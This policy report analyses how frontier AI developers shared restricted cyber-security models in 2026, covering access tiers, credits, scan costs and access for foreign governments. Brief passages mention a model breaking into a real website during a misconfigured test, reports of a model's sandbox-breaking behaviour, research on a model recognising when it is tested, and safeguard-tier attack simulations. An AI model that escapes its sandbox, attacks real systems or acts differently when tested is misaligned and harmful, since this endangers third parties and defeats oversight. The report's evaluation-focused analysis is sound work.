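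However, the experiment doesn't show that outsiders need a restricted model. Opus 4.8, which succeeded on all ten failures, was available to the public, and it answered when Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request in June. A researcher who ran into the limit on AI development would therefore still have been able to use Opus 4.8. The experiment also can't show how much better a stronger model would have done, because its score was already perfect. Testing a public model and a restricted one on a harder set of failures would measure how much the restricted model would help outsiders.

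Developers' own staff get the strongest models first. Lambert estimated that Anthropic had finished training Fable 5's underlying model more than two months before the public could use it. If a better model lets a team inside the company finish a project in two weeks while an outside team needs three, the inside team will complete 26 projects in a year and the outside team 17. The extra research may still make the world safer, but a larger share of safety research then comes from people whose employer has an interest in the results. These researchers may be less inclined to study whether the company's models are too dangerous to release.

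### The risks of opening up

Each person with deep access to a model is another possible route for stealing it. Anthropic wrote in its June system card that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A small nonprofit is unlikely to have better defences than Anthropic. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key for public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it is now a much more attractive target because it has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

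Outside tests can also cause harm directly. In one that OpenAI described, its models were supposed to attack a simulated target without internet access. A configuration mistake left them connected, the simulated target happened to have the same name as a real domain, and one model broke into the real website. Developers have made similar mistakes in their own tests, including the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the incident is a reason to improve test environments rather than to keep testing in-house.

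Access can also help rivals. An evaluator who learns how a company trains its models may later take that knowledge to a competitor. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors therefore cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Safety work can speed up capabilities too. A method for finding out why a training run went wrong may make the next model both safer and cheaper to build, and Goodfire's task at OpenAI includes both debugging training runs and aligning models. Anthropic's worry about helping less careful developers applies to published safety research as much as to answers from Fable 5.

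These risks depend heavily on how a developer provides access. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not stop evaluations that are critical for safety. It proposes giving evaluators only the access and data a task requires, for a limited time, and includes an Access–Risk Matrix that matches each kind of access to the threats it creates. RUSI has also set up a taskforce of experts from AI companies, evaluators and information security to work on the problem.

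Under such rules, a university team could spend three months studying how Mythos 5 recognises tests, working on Anthropic's own machines. The team could run experiments on the model's internal states but could not copy the weights, and it would have no reason to see customer data or training code. Anthropic would still take on some risk and have to supervise the visitors. A developer that can host six METR employees with far broader access could probably manage a few such teams. A team from a second university could then repeat the experiment on the same model.

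## Which customers and countries get the higher tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI first gave their restricted security models mainly to large American companies. Smaller organisations and foreign governments mostly got access later, sometimes to an older model or through a product with narrower uses. The figures below for the main programmes come from the developers' own announcements.

| Programme | Date in 2026 | Organisations | Sectors | Countries |
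|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, first group (Anthropic) | 7 April | 11 named partners and over 40 others | Technology, security, banking, open-source software | All 11 named partners have US headquarters |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, first named participants (OpenAI) | 16 April | 17 | Finance, security, technology | All 17 have US headquarters |
| Project Glasswing, second group (Anthropic) | 2 June | About 150 | Power, water, healthcare, communications, hardware | More than 15 |
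| Fairwind Program (Google) | September | More than 650 | Governments, critical infrastructure, technology platforms | No figure given |
| Daybreak, allied governments (OpenAI) | 17 November | NATO, ENISA and agencies of four countries | Government cyber defence | France, Germany, Poland, Ukraine |

Of Glasswing's 11 named launch partners, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing. Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA make devices, chips or network equipment, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

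Much less is known about the other members. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June. The Financial Times identified a few, including Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange and the login company Okta, according to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*. The telecoms company BT announced that it was the first British company to join. Without a full list, outsiders can't check Anthropic's estimate that an attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

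OpenAI named 17 participants in its programme in April, and eight of them were banks or investment firms. Five of the 17 were also Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Cloudflare was also an early but less prominent Glasswing member, which brings the overlap to at least six. Oracle was probably a seventh, since Anthropic listed Oracle's faster repairs among Glasswing's early results.

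A company in both programmes can use one model to find flaws that the other misses. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that in November an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. But overlap also means that the two programmes protect fewer organisations than their combined membership figures, because the lists of 11 and 17 names include only 23 different organisations.

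### Credits, prices and the cost of a scan

Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits would average about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so Glasswing members. Of the $4 million in cash the company gave open-source groups, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, also in credits, for organisations that help maintainers secure their software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

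OpenAI began with $10 million in credits. The first recipients included Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, all much smaller than the banks on its list of participants. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, described the whole sum as AI credits, but OpenAI's announcement also counted training and support, so the free model use is worth less than that.

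Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, because the developer pays only for the computing. Members who use up their credits pay by the token, at a higher rate for a model's output than for its input. These prices fell quickly during 2026. Mythos 5 cost the same as the public Fable 5, so Anthropic did not charge its partners extra for looser safeguards.

To illustrate these prices, suppose a model scans a mid-sized program of 500,000 lines, split into 2,500 files of 200 lines each. It examines each file in 20 steps. At each step it reads 20,000 tokens, including related code and its own earlier notes, and writes 500. The whole scan uses 1 billion input tokens and 25 million output tokens.

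| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | $25 / $125 | $28,125 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | $10 / $50 | $11,250 |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | $8 / $40 | $9,000 |

Discounts for text the model has already read could lower these figures considerably, while a more thorough search would raise them. Anthropic also offers a faster mode of Mythos 5.2 at twice the price. A person must also check the scan's results. If the scan flags 100 possible flaws and an engineer who costs $75 an hour spends two hours on each, checking them costs $15,000, more than the scan.

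A large vendor can easily afford this. The payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to update a program of 50 million lines. By the same method, scanning a program of that size would cost about $900,000. A hospital that scanned its 500,000 lines of code every month would pay $108,000 a year for tokens alone, roughly the cost of another engineer.

Price also limited who could use the public model. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy credits to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to standard plans. The planned free period ended while the export directive kept the model offline.

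### Which companies gain

Early access gives security vendors more time to build products. A vendor that joined Glasswing in April got a Mythos model six months before Anthropic let security teams in general apply for one. Competitors outside the group had to build on public models, which block or reroute many of the requests a security product makes. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

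It is less clear how much the early members have gained commercially. The security vendor Rapid7 wrote that it was using Mythos Preview internally at first, to make its products more secure and improve its research. This may improve a product without winning any customers. Economists would have to compare the sales of vendors inside and outside the programmes to measure the effect on competition, but the developers keep most of the membership secret.

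Later programmes turned some vendors into distributors. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that OpenAI began working with security companies in June to put its tools into their products, and that Anthropic started similar partnerships in August. A hospital that gets help this way has to buy from a vendor the developer has chosen, so a start-up with a better product but no partnership may lose the sale.

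As Glasswing partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft benefit because they used Mythos Preview to secure their own products and because they sell other members access to it through their cloud services. Google also develops competing models. By giving these companies early access, Anthropic protected a very large number of cloud customers, but it also gave the companies a head start over smaller cloud providers.

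Developers gain customers and feedback that helps them improve their safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* pointed out that Anthropic sells Claude Security as protection against the kind of threat it publicises through Glasswing. This gives the company a reason to exaggerate the danger. However, government testers have also found that such models are very good at attacking networks, so Anthropic did not invent the threat.

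Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, and customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme, though they get a narrower service than verified users. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that the model returns only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. This seems a sensible way to reach more defenders, because an attacker with an Enterprise account could not simply ask for an exploit. But it also makes access to the strongest model depend partly on whether a customer can pay for an Enterprise plan.

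### Who waits or goes without

Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers of Anthropic's or OpenAI's programme. Anthropic measured how much this matters by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage attacks, five times each, under each tier's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
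|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The low score for Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals, shows that its safeguards work as intended. But on this test, a self-employed penetration tester with a client's written permission is blocked almost as often as the public, while an employee of a large testing firm, who may be equally skilled and honest, isn't blocked at all.

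Small security vendors, volunteer maintainers and hospitals are better off than they were in April because they can all now apply for Defense Access. Once approved, the hospital engineer would still need money for tokens and time to check the results. Anthropic's new programme for critical infrastructure sends engineers to work on site, which addresses the staff shortage more directly than credits do.

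Outsiders also have to keep up with the extra patches from vendors that have access. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular, quoted by SC Media, advised organisations to list all the software they depend on, since they can't patch a program they don't know they have. A large bank probably has such a list already, but a small water utility may have to make one.

When Glasswing's members moved to the top tier of Anthropic's verification programme in October, they did not need a new review for the models they already used, as new applicants do. A company that Anthropic picked for Glasswing in April may therefore keep an advantage over an equally qualified competitor that applied in October.

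### The case for favouring large organisations

Supporters of this pattern argue that large firms protect many users at once and can guard a dangerous model better than small firms. Good evidence supports the first claim. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, while Anthropic's scans of open-source software found about 5,500 between April and October. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and every customer who installed it benefited.

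The total of 129,000 flaws is a rough figure. It comes from only 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The average is about 3,900 flaws per report, but a few very large companies may account for most of them. About a quarter of the flaws found by partners and Anthropic's own scans combined were rated high or critical, either by Anthropic or in ratings it collected. The figures count discoveries rather than reductions in risk, and Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

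Nobody has published comparable evidence for the second claim. A large bank has a bigger security team than a small vendor, but it also has more employees who could misuse the model or lose a login. Limiting the number of users reduces the risk of a leak, but if two firms each give ten people access, that doesn't show that the one with 100,000 employees is a safer choice than the one with 50.

A small organisation can also protect many users. Mozilla is much smaller than Google, but its fixes reach everyone who uses Firefox. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as the previous version.

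### Access outside the United States

European institutions got OpenAI's models sooner than Anthropic's. In May 2026, OpenAI gave dozens of European organisations access to its latest models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. These organisations included Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish companies BBVA and Telefónica, and the British security firm Sophos, as Ziyauddin reported in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Programme*. OpenAI also offered access to the European Commission, whose spokesperson said Anthropic had been less forthcoming.

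Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Glasswing in late May. The two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access the agency would get, though some news reports treated the matter as settled. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. Selected partners had received that model three months earlier, according to Euronews. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days before the Commission's announcement.

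The export directive explains only part of this delay. The government issued it about two weeks after Anthropic's offer and withdrew it more than two months before ENISA got access. Bloomberg reported that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after the government eased the restrictions. Outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining delay came from Anthropic, ENISA or American officials.

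The UK is a close ally, and its AI Security Institute was among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, but according to Bloomberg's source, the institute did not get Mythos 5.1. By November it was again testing Anthropic's newest model before release. Foreign companies still need a review by the American government to get Anthropic's top tier, so a French grid operator's access depends on officials who aren't accountable to French voters.

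OpenAI kept expanding access for allied governments. In September it offered Daybreak to Ukraine, whose national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. By November, Daybreak's users also included NATO and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month, which would cost about $2.4 million at the input price of Mythos 5.2, though OpenAI's price may differ. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, Dylan Browne, who heads NATO's communications and information agency, said the alliance would study its token use to control costs and compare suppliers.

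The first European results suggest that keeping foreign defenders out would also leave Americans less protected. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and the makers have fixed all four. In a wider review that used several AI models to examine 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Poland's response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Anyone with an affected router can install them, including American companies that never applied for access to any model.
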